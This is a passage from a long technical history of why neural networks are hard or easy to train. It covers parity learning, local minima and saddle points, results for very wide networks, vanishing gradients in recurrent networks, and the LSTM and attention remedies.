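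The other assumption is that the learner must use one particular network. Blum and Rivest rejected it in the paper itself, writing that a set of examples that is hard for one network may become easy to learn after a change of network and input encoding. In their example, the output unit computes XOR, so the network answers yes when exactly one of the two hidden sums exceeds its threshold. Leaving aside exact ties, this happens when subtracting each threshold from its sum gives two numbers whose product is negative. Multiplying out that product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A perceptron that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore fit the same examples. It has many more weights than the network it replaces (5,050 for 100 original inputs), but linear programming finds them in polynomial time.

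A larger network can have the same effect. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) considered a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. The earlier weights can then stay at their random starting values, and only the output weights need training. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 such units, this means solving 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns, which is generally easy. They conceded that networks this large would overfit. In an experiment with more moderate sizes, they generated data from a random network with 60 hidden units and trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 units on it. The larger networks learned much faster. So the difficulty in the theorems comes partly from requiring the network to have no more units than it needs.

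Some learning problems remain hard even when the learner may use any network or any other program. Livni and colleagues describe a result of this kind. If certain cryptographic problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the output of every two-layer network for every possible distribution of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly concludes that such theorems do not make practical networks unlearnable. They show that any guarantee of efficient training has to assume something about the data.

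### Hidden parities and the slope of the error

Parity remains hard for gradient descent, and the reason is now much clearer than in 1988. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on random strings of d bits to predict the parity of a secret subset of the bits. The hidden layer had 10d units, more than enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

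They traced the failure to the slope of the error. With d input bits there are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the parities of any two agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The slope is an average, over all inputs, of the right answer multiplied by how the network's output responds to each weight. One pattern of responses can closely match only a few of many uncorrelated sets of answers. The slope is therefore nearly the same for almost every secret subset, and following it gives almost no information about which subset is the right one. They proved that the variance of the slope between subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G limits how strongly the output responds to the weights. For 30 bits, the typical difference is at most G/32,768. The bound holds for every architecture, including deeper and wider networks.

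The data still contains enough information to find the subset. Each example gives one linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough to solve for 30 unknown bits by school algebra. This method fails if some of the answers are wrong. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the running time of the best known algorithm for noisy parity as 2 to the power of roughly d/log d, which is still close to exponential. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples per step, must fail. The right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the slopes for individual examples.

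The task becomes manageable if the secret subset is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered. All of them could learn it within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, where n is the length of the string and k the size of the subset. This is close to the theoretical minimum for gradient descent with noise, although the growth became worse on longer strings. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. During the plateau, the weights on the relevant bits were growing slowly because their gradients differed slightly from those of the other weights. Random search would sometimes have succeeded early by luck, but this never happened in a million trials.

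Such small subsets still count as a serious test. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tested a faster training method on two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that researchers conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ steps for a subset of k out of d bits, and have proved this under specific assumptions. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps for three bits out of 100 and 10¹⁸ for ten.

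### Parity in small steps

Training a network on the intermediate steps can make parity easier to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each with one slanted line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping a particular way was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, it stopped making progress as the number of images grew. When they also trained it on the slope of each line, it learned quickly. Papert had made a similar point about XOR, which he saw as a set of easy tasks that become hard when a network must learn them together.

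Language models can do this by writing out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. For parity, each step needs only the running result and the next bit, so a problem with 256 inputs becomes 256 problems with two inputs each. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on such steps answered perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits. When the experimenters erased the steps, accuracy fell to between 49% and 51%. Models without written steps also succeeded in 15 of 18 runs when training gave them denser feedback than the final answer alone. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a much better theoretical guarantee for learning full parity with a chain of thought than without one.

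Tesauro and Janssens were therefore right about the setting they measured, in which a network learns parity from final answers alone, and right to recommend looking for other procedures for such problems. But they attributed some of the difficulty to local minima, and parity can be hard to learn even without bad ones. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped network in which no bad local minimum blocks learning parity. From a half-learned state there is always a path downhill, but it starts out extremely flat. The error falls at most in proportion to the distance moved raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, moving a tenth of a unit lowers the error by roughly one part in ten billion.

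## Local minima

Before 2012, when a backpropagation run stalled, researchers usually suspected a local minimum. Tesauro and Janssens, for example, counted every run on the parity problem that missed their cutoff as stuck in one. Several mathematicians proved that gradient descent can stop at a poor setting of the weights, even in networks as small as a single unit, but researchers were still only assuming that large networks would often get stuck this way.

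### Minima, saddles and plateaus

A critical point is a setting of the weights where the error has no slope in any direction, so gradient descent stops there. At a local minimum, no direction leads down. At a *saddle point*, the error rises in some directions and falls in others, as it does on a mountain pass. A *plateau* is a region where the slope is nearly zero, so training continues very slowly.

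Auer and colleagues give an example of a unit with one weight. The unit applies the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. It has two training examples, an input of 10 with a correct output of 0.55 and an input of 0.7 with a correct output of 0.25. The first requires a weight of about 0.02 and the second a weight of about −1.57, so no weight fits both.

| Weight | Total squared error | Feature of the curve |
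|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.365 | plateau |
| −1.57 | 0.302 | local minimum |
| −0.53 | 0.322 | top of the hump between the minima |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | lowest point |

Training that starts at −1 ends at −1.57, where the error is almost five times the lowest possible, while training that starts at 0 reaches the lowest point. At −10 the slope is only about −0.0003, so gradient descent hardly moves.

A saddle point needs at least two weights. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) uses a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should output 1 for an input of 1. The error is (1 − w₁w₂)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the error is 1 and the slope is zero. Raising both weights to 0.5 lowers the error to 0.56, but moving them to 0.5 and −0.5 raises it to 1.56, so the point where both weights are zero is a saddle.

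If training starts close to the saddle, with both weights at 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the error is still 0.99 after ten steps, but it falls to 0.75 after twenty and 0.007 after thirty. Someone who stopped after ten steps might have blamed a local minimum, although every minimum of this error surface has an error of zero. A cutoff like Tesauro and Janssens's cannot distinguish between slow progress near a saddle and being stuck in a local minimum.

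### The argument and the theorems behind it

The argument against large networks went as follows:

- The error surface of a network is not convex. The total error is a sum over the training examples, and the error on each example can be lowest at different weights.
- Gradient descent only goes downhill, so it cannot climb out of a minimum.
- Larger networks have more local minima.
- Therefore a large network will usually get stuck at a poor setting.

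Minsky and Papert's 1988 warning about hill-climbing was a looser version of this argument. The theorems of the time support the argument's first three steps, sometimes for surprisingly simple networks.

In *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, Sontag and Sussmann (1989) refuted what they called "folk knowledge", that a network without hidden units has no bad minima. They proved that the squared error of a single tanh unit with five weights can have a local minimum that is not the global one. Their training set has 125 examples but only 11 different patterns of 1 and −1, and the correct output is always 1. Five of the patterns are opposites of five others. The unit gives opposite outputs for opposite patterns, so it cannot get both right. Sontag and Sussmann didn't know whether a much smaller example exists, and conceded that real problems might not have such features.

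Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, used examples that are *linearly separable*, meaning that one weighted sum and a threshold can classify them all correctly. A perceptron always learns such examples. On one of their training sets, backpropagation is certain to fail, because the error has only one minimum and the weights there misclassify some examples. Another set has four points in the plane, and its local minima attract training from a large range of starting weights. They also showed that networks with hidden layers can fail in this way.

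Part of the trouble was the use of squared error. If the target is 0.9 and the unit outputs 0.99, this measure penalizes the excess, even though the classification is right. Training may then misclassify one example to reduce the excess on others. Sontag and Sussmann proved that if the error measure ignores such excess and the examples are linearly separable, gradient descent reaches a correct solution from any starting point in a finite number of steps.

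Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the Problem of Local Minima in Backpropagation*, proved that backpropagation converges if the classes are linearly separable and the network meets certain conditions. But they also described a simple case in which training gets stuck although weights with zero error exist. vdkann's *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks* reproduces an example from a review by Gori and Monica Bianchini. The example adds a fifth point, midway between the four XOR patterns and in the negative class, which gives the error surface bad local minima.

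The convergence proof was of limited use because it covered linearly separable problems, which a perceptron can already solve. Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that such theorems also consider only true local minima, ignoring plateaus, and set no limit on training time.

Auer and colleagues proved that a single logistic unit with d inputs and n training examples can have ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs can produce 25 minima, and 1,000 examples with 100 inputs can produce 10¹⁰⁰.

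With a single weight, adding an example with a very large input creates a new dip in the error close to w = 0. The older dips survive because the error on the new example is almost flat where they are, so n examples can produce n dips. With several weights, each weight can have its own examples, in which all the other inputs are zero. The total error is then a sum of separate curves, one for each weight, and any combination of one dip from each curve is a local minimum. Two weights with five dips each give 5 × 5 = 25 local minima.

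This result requires examples that contradict each other, so that no weights fit them all. Otherwise, the unit has no bad local minima. The result also depends on the error measure. With the cross-entropy loss, which is based on the logarithm of the probability that the unit gives to the right answer, the error of a single logistic unit is convex even when the examples contradict each other. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data would ever produce exponentially many minima.

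Hidden layers make the error non-convex again whatever the loss, and they increase the number of minima. Many of these minima are copies of each other. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes, and neither does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit. With ten hidden tanh units, a typical minimum has about 3.7 billion copies, all with the same error. The number of minima therefore grows enormously with the size of the network, even if none of them is bad.

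### Linear networks and practical experience

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied linear networks, whose units have no squashing curve. The error of such a network is still not convex in the weights, because the weights of different layers multiply each other, as in the two-weight example. Baldi and Hornik found all the critical points. In a network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs, the main ones correspond to the 120 ways of choosing 3 of the 10 principal directions in the data. One choice gives the global minimum. The other 119 give saddle points, and all the remaining critical points are saddle points too.

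Baldi and Hornik's result concerned networks that can compute only linear functions. Simulations had led several people to believe that local minima did little harm in nonlinear networks, but Baldi and Hornik wrote that no analytical result yet supported this. Baldi added in a related paper that saddles with lower error are harder to escape, because fewer directions lead down from them.

Kawaguchi (2016) generalized the linear result in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proving that every local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth and width. His extension to nonlinear networks needs an independence assumption that does not hold in practice.

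Another encouraging result, according to Lawrence and colleagues, was Yu's 1992 proof that a network with one hidden layer has no local minima if it has at least t − 1 hidden units for t different training inputs. They noted that this may be impractical when t is large. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, the hidden layer would need about 47 million weights, some 30 times as many as the largest speech networks of the time had. The claim was also too strong, because Ding, Li and Sun proved in 2019 that nonlinear networks of any width can have bad local minima.

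People who trained networks reported few problems with local minima. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams concluded that local minima were not a serious obstacle. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), they said that networks very rarely got stuck in poor minima, and that they had seen this only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that adding a few more connections creates extra dimensions in weight space, which provide paths around the barriers.

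This was a good guess, but their experience came from small tasks. Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, found that slight differences in starting weights could determine whether a network learned a simple logical function. None of the networks that Lawrence and colleagues trained reached zero error, which they knew was possible, although the larger ones came closer on average. So practitioners often found good enough solutions, but neither they nor the theorists knew why.

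### Saddle points in high dimensions

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points were the real obstacle in large networks. They started from the fact that a critical point is a local minimum only if the error curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, one critical point in 1,024 would be a minimum in a network with 10 weights, and about one in 10³⁰ in a network with 100.

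The directions are not independent, and the balance between up and down depends on the error. In 2007 the physicists Bray and Dean analysed random functions of many variables and found that a large share of directions curve downwards at critical points with a high error. This share shrinks as the error falls. Almost all critical points far above the global minimum are therefore saddles, and almost all local minima have an error close to the lowest possible.

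The prediction came from random functions, so Dauphin and colleagues tested it on neural networks. They trained small networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels to keep the computations exact. To find critical points, they used Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps and converges to saddles as readily as to minima. For MNIST they ran 100 searches from points near the path of training and 100 from random weights, and for CIFAR-10 they searched from 100 separately trained networks. On both datasets, critical points with higher error curved downward in a larger share of directions.

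"Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization" (Dauphin et al., 2014) showed that training can stall at a point that is not a local minimum. Dauphin and his colleagues trained a network with seven hidden layers to compress and reconstruct MNIST images, and ordinary gradient descent stopped improving at an error of 1.0. They then continued from the same weights with a modified Newton method that moves away from saddle points, and the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69.

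The searches covered only small networks and found critical points near where they began, so they could easily have missed bad minima elsewhere. Still, the experiments undermined the assumption that high error at the end of training is a sign of a local minimum. In their 2015 review *Deep Learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that poor local minima are "rarely a problem with large networks".

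### The straight line from start to solution

Goodfellow and colleagues tried a simpler test. They measured the error at points along the straight line from the weights before training to the weights after it. In the two-weight example, the error is about 0.88, 0.56 and 0.19 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The curve is flat at first and then falls smoothly to zero.

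"Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems" reports the same basic error curve along the straight line from initial to trained parameters in all seven models tested, including convolutional networks and a recurrent network trained on text. On MNIST, a check of 200 points along the line found no small bumps. However, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a low barrier near the start, and one model had a second minimum with a high error, which training had passed at a distance. The paper concludes that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

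The straight line between two separately trained solutions did cross a barrier of higher error, but such a barrier can separate two equally good solutions. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero error, but the line between them crosses the saddle at (0, 0), where the error is 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only networks known to perform well. If gradient descent succeeds only where there are no obstacles, their sample would have excluded the failures. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed their result for MNIST but not for modern networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the error stayed close to its starting level for most of the line. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the error at the 100 points did not improve until the very end.

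Frankle also drew lines from later points in training to the final weights. On CIFAR-10, a barrier appeared after about 16 of 62,560 training steps. For ResNet-50, it appeared after about 256 of 112,590 steps and disappeared only after about 50,000.

Yet all of these networks trained to their usual accuracy. Training can take a curved path around a barrier on the straight line. Frankle's results therefore remove one explanation of why training works, but they give no reason to expect it to fail.

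### Small networks that do get stuck

Gradient descent can get stuck in poor local minima even under simple conditions. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each network adds up the outputs of its hidden units. A network with n hidden units learns to imitate another with k hidden units, which supplies the correct answers. The inputs are random, and the error is averaged over all possible inputs, so a lack of data cannot cause any failure.

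Bad local minima provably exist for every k from 6 to 20 when n equals k. The proof starts from a point where gradient descent had almost stopped and the error was still clearly positive. A computer then checked, using arithmetic that accounts for rounding errors, that the slope there was tiny and the error curved upwards in every direction. These checks prove that a true local minimum lies very close by.

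They also ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of k and n up to 20, with new random starting weights each time. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a bad local minimum.

| Units in the target network | Same number of units | One extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested |

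No bad minima turned up in networks with two or more extra units, although the tests went only up to 20 units. Rumelhart and colleagues had similarly reported in 1986 that networks got stuck when they had just enough connections. The old argument was right that training gets stuck more and more often if the task and the network grow together and the network has no units to spare.

Networks stuck at these minima had not found the exact solution, but they had learned most of the task. With 20 units in each network, the average error at the bad minima was 0.033. By my calculation from the paper's formula, a network that always gave the average answer would have an error of about 3.4, so the stuck networks had removed about 99% of that error.

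### Very wide networks

If a few spare units help, a large surplus might remove the problem altogether, and from 2018 theorists proved this under certain conditions. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) studied ReLU networks of any depth, assuming that no two training inputs are identical and that every layer is wide enough. The required width is a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. Under these conditions, gradient descent from random weights almost certainly brings the training error as close to zero as desired, in a number of steps that is also polynomial.

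The proof relies on the fact that a very wide network can fit all the examples while its weights stay close to their starting values, because many tiny changes add up. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that within this small region, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the error. The gradient can therefore be zero only where the error is zero, so the region contains no bad minima or saddles. Each training step also removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error. If that share is 1%, 1,000 steps leave at most about 0.004% of the original error.

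This is consistent with Blum and Rivest's theorem, which is about a network of fixed size. It is also consistent with the proof that bad minima can exist at any width, because training starts in a region without them and reaches a solution before leaving that region.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues admit that the polynomials in their guarantee are very large and may not apply to practical networks, and that in practice the weights often move further than the proof allows. The guarantee also covers only training error. It holds even if the labels are random, when nothing the network learns could help with new examples.

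Later theorems require far fewer weights. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) gives a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer once the number of weights exceeds the square of the number of examples, apart from a factor that depends on the data. For the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, that square is 1.44 trillion, while the winning network of 2012 had 60 million weights. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) proved a guarantee for deep networks whose number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of examples. They also proved that the number of weights can't grow more slowly than this, except by a logarithmic factor.

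A guarantee of zero training error does not fit large language models well. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than its number of weights, and did not come close to predicting all of them correctly, so such a guarantee cannot explain why gradient descent worked so well on it.

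## Vanishing gradients over time in recurrent networks

Even without bad local minima, training stalls if the gradients for important weights are close to zero. In the 1990s this problem was a central objection to recurrent networks, which process speech, text and other sequences one step at a time. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, explained the cause in 1991. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues argued that no such network could both store information reliably and learn efficiently what to store.

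### Unrolling a network through time

A recurrent network feeds its units' outputs back into itself at the next time step. The state at step 10 therefore depends on the state at step 9, which depends on the state at step 8, and so on back to the start. This means a recurrent network can in principle keep information for any length of time, whereas a layered network that receives only the last ten inputs cannot use earlier ones.

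*Backpropagation through time* trains a recurrent network by first unrolling it into a layered one, with one copy of the network for each time step and each copy connected to the next. A sequence of 100 steps gives a network with about 100 layers, all sharing the same weights. In his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), Hochreiter credits Minsky and Papert with showing that every recurrent network has such a layered equivalent when the sequence is finite.

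Because the copies share their weights, the slope for a weight is the sum of the contributions from each copy. If an input at step 1 determines the right answer at step 100, the useful contribution comes from the first copies, and the error signal must pass back through all the later copies to reach them.

### The product of factors

Consider a single unit that feeds its output back to itself through a weight w. When the error signal moves back by one step, backpropagation multiplies it by w and by the slope of the squashing curve at that step. After q steps, it has multiplied the signal by q such factors:

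(slope at step t − 1 × w) × (slope at step t − 2 × w) × … × (slope at step t − q × w)

If every factor is 0.9, about 35% of the signal remains after 10 steps and about 0.003% after 100. If every factor is 1.1, the signal is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. A small change in the factor can therefore make the signal vanish or explode, and only a factor of exactly 1 keeps it constant.

Hochreiter used the logistic curve, whose slope never exceeds 0.25, so the factor is below 1 whenever the weight is below 4. In his experiments the units' outputs mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8, where the average slope is 0.22. With a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal remains after ten steps.

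With n units, the signal can travel along many paths, and the total is the sum over all of them. Ten units and ten steps give a billion paths between two given units. The total can still vanish, because some paths contribute positive amounts and others negative ones. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gives an upper bound on the signal when every weight is smaller than 4/n. With ten units and weights of at most 0.2, the bound after q steps is 10 × 0.5^q, which is about 0.00001 after 20 steps.

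Neither larger weights nor a larger step size solves the problem. Larger weights push the units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. If a unit's previous output was 1 and it has no other input, a weight of 1.5 gives a factor of 0.22 and a weight of 10 gives 0.0005. A larger step size magnifies the contributions from recent and distant time steps equally, so the network still learns almost entirely from recent inputs.

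### Bengio, Simard and Frasconi's trade-off

The vanishing signal might have been a fault of badly chosen weights. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, argued that it follows from what a memory has to do. They set three requirements for a useful system: it must store information for an arbitrary time, resist irrelevant fluctuations in its input, and be trainable in reasonable time. Their argument runs as follows:

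- To store one bit, the network's state must stay in one region if the bit is 1 and in another if it is 0.
- Irrelevant inputs push the state around at every step. To stay in its region, the state must be drawn back towards an *attractor*, a state (or set of states) to which the network returns when left alone.
- The pull is reliable only where the network brings neighbouring states closer together at each step, so that the derivative of the new state with respect to the old one is smaller than 1. Where the derivative is larger than 1, a small disturbance grows and can carry the state over to the wrong attractor.
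- The derivative over many steps is the product of the derivatives at each step, so inside the safe region it shrinks exponentially.
- The slope for the weights depends on this product, so the event that set the bit has almost no influence on training.

They proved the two main steps as theorems. If the irrelevant inputs are small enough, the state stays within a fixed distance of the path it would have taken without them. Under the same kind of secure storage, the derivative tends to zero. A network that stores a bit in this way therefore cannot be both resistant to noise and efficiently trainable by gradient descent.

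A single tanh unit shows the trade-off. At each step it computes a = w × tanh(previous a) + input. If w is greater than 1, a settles at one of two opposite values, and its sign stores the bit. The figures below follow from this equation.

| Weight w | Resting values of a | Steady opposing input that erases the bit | Factor per step at rest | Signal left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.89 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
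| 2 | ±1.9 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The larger weight makes the memory almost seven times as resistant to a steady disturbance, but it leaves far less of the error signal.

Bengio and colleagues trained this unit to classify sequences in which the first three steps determine the class and the remaining inputs are random noise. The unit had to give its answer at the end of the sequence. The researchers left out the part of the network that would recognise the class and let gradient descent set the unit's first three inputs directly. If gradient descent could not find three suitable inputs, it was very unlikely to train a whole network to produce them.

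In one test, they used sequences of 20 steps and did 18 runs for each combination of noise level and initial weight. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the initial weight small. In another, they kept the noise variance at 0.2 and the weight at 1.25, trained only the inputs and varied the length of the sequence. Success became extremely rare as the sequences grew longer. They do not report how many runs they did in this second test.

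The second test is weaker evidence for vanishing gradients than it seems. Noise with a variance of 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.45, while a steady input of 0.08 is enough to erase a bit at a weight of 1.25. Over a long sequence, the noise would often have flipped the sign regardless of the first three inputs. Some of the failures therefore probably came from losing the bit, the other half of the trade-off, rather than from vanishing gradients.

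Bengio and colleagues also compared six training methods on this and two harder tasks. Standard backpropagation got worse as the sequences grew longer, and so did two variants that took larger steps where the error surface was flat. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse setting, performed well on all three tasks but needed about ten times as much training as the other methods. Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes less efficient as the gap widens, though training can still succeed on individual tasks. Starting with short sequences can help a great deal when a task has short versions. They did not show that the trade-off also applies to chaotic attractors.

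Hochreiter had nearly identified the same trade-off in 1991. He calculated that a logistic unit with two symmetrical resting states passes the error back unchanged only if its weight is 4 and its output is exactly ½, and at those values the two resting states merge into one. He concluded that attractors and a constant error signal are contradictory aims.

### The long short-term memory cell

The thesis also contained the beginnings of a solution. The simplest way to keep the factor at 1 at every step is to use a unit with no squashing curve, so that its slope is always 1, and with a fixed weight of 1 on itself. Such a unit keeps its value and adds new input to it. Hochreiter tested one on sequences whose first symbol determined the answer 100 steps later. In five runs it needed between 4,000 and 5,600 sequences to bring the largest error down to between 0.1 and 0.3. Some of his test runs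 took up to a week on his workstations, and he could not make as many comparisons as he wanted.

The plain unit has a serious weakness. Each irrelevant input also adds to the stored value, so the unit has no resistance to noise. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved this in 1997 with the *long short-term memory* cell, or LSTM, which places the plain unit between two *gates*. A gate is a unit whose output between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal, and training sets its weights like any others. The cell works as follows:

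- New content = old content + input gate × squashed input.
- Output = output gate × squashed content.

If a cell stores the value 0.8 and the irrelevant inputs are at most 0.5 in size, an input gate of 0.001 lets that value change by at most 0.05 in 100 steps. The error signal shrinks or grows when it enters the cell through the output gate and when it leaves through the input gate, but each step in between multiplies it by exactly 1, so the total scaling doesn't depend on the number of steps.

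The LSTM cell resists noise without an attractor, so the premise that a memory needs one was wrong. The 1994 theorems cover states that the network's own dynamics pull back into place. Nothing pulls the cell's content back, and the gate protects it by keeping disturbances out. This also lets the cell store any number, whereas a unit with two attractors can store only one bit. In one of the 1997 tests, the network had to remember two real numbers from a long sequence and output their sum. With 93 weights and at least 500 steps between the later number and the answer, it got on average one of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

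Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose new tests because the old ones were too easy. They had found that repeatedly guessing all the weights at random solved two of the tasks Bengio and his colleagues had used faster than any published method. Bengio replied that guessing might do worse with different inputs or noise.

In the simplest of the new tests, the network had to predict each symbol of a sequence and repeat the first one at the end. With a gap of 4 steps, an ordinary recurrent network succeeded in 78% of runs at best. With 10 steps, it failed in every run, even after five million sequences. With 100 steps, the LSTM network succeeded in all 18 runs, after an average of 5,040 sequences. The gap at which ordinary training fails depends on the task, though. In his thesis, Hochreiter had trained an ordinary recurrent network across 10 steps, using 5,000 to 50,000 sequences, on a task where it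 had only one output to get right.

In a harder test, a long stretch of random symbols separated the important symbol from the answer. The table gives the average number of training sequences the LSTM network needed over 20 runs.

| Random symbols to bridge (at least) | Different random symbols | Weights | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 364 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 664 | 31,000 |
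| 500 | 500 | 3,064 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,064 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 364 | 203,000 |

A gap 20 times as long required only about 1.6 times as many training sequences if the number of different symbols grew too. With a fixed set of 50 symbols, each one appeared more often and disturbed the weights more, and training took almost seven times as long. In both cases, training time grew far less than exponentially with the length of the gap.

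All these tests used artificial data, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber listed tasks that the cell did not solve, such as parity over 500 steps. An LSTM network behaves much like a layered network that receives the whole sequence at once, so it has the same difficulty with parity even though its error signal does not fade. It also has trouble telling whether something happened 99 or 100 steps ago.

Results on real data came later. *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) mentions promising LSTM results on phoneme classification in 2005 and handwriting recognition in 2009. So when neural networks broke through in 2012, the main obstacle to long memory had had a working remedy for 15 years. Later versions of the cell usually add a *forget gate*, which multiplies the old content by a number between 0 and 1. The signal can then fade again, but at a rate the network learns.

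### Clipping the exploding signal

When the factors exceed 1, a single training step can move the weights much too far. *Gradient clipping* addresses this by limiting the length of the gradient, the list of all the slopes. If the limit is 5 and two weights have slopes of 300 and 400, the gradient has a length of 500, and clipping scales the slopes down to 3 and 4 without changing the direction of the step. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) proposed this method, and the review *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) also credits an earlier version by Mikolov in 2012. According to the review, the exact limit matters little, and clipping improved both training and test error on a standard collection of English text.

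Clipping does not answer the 1994 argument, because it cannot restore a signal that has vanished. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explain why vanishing is the harder problem. An exploding gradient is easy to detect from its length. A gradient near zero can mean that the distant input is irrelevant or that the network has not yet learned to use it, and the gradient alone is not enough to tell which. Pascanu and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the signal from changing size as it travels back through the time steps, which pushes the network to stay sensitive to distant inputs whether or not the task requires it.

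### Attention and shorter paths

Multiplying fewer factors can also keep the product from vanishing. In the 1980s, *time-delay* networks passed some activations forward over several steps at once. Hochreiter observed in 1998, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, that the error can flow back through these connections as shortcuts. With jumps of 10 steps, the error crosses 100 steps in 10 multiplications, so a factor of 0.9 leaves 35% of it instead of 0.003%. But longer delays need more weights, so this remedy becomes less practical as the gap grows.

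*Attention*, which Bengio and two colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2014, removes most of this problem. At each position, the network scores every earlier position based on the content at both, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the earlier contents in proportion to these shares. It uses the same learned weights to compute scores at every distance, so longer sequences don't need more weights. The error signal reaches a position 1,000 steps back directly. If that position had a share of 0.2, the signal is multiplied by roughly 0.2 once, rather than shrinking at each of the 1,000 steps.

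Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, use attention without any recurrence. The number of factors therefore depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text, and the error no longer has to pass through every moment between cause and effect. Attention takes more arithmetic and memory, since a sequence of 1,000 positions has about 500,000 pairs to score.

### What remains of the trade-off

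Recurrent networks have also improved without attention. In *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mikolov and colleagues kept part of the recurrent weights close to the identity matrix, so that some units mostly copy their previous value. A unit that keeps 99% of its value at each step retains 37% of the signal after 100 steps, while one that keeps 95% retains only 0.6%. In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) used the identity matrix or a scaled version of it only to initialize the recurrent weights.

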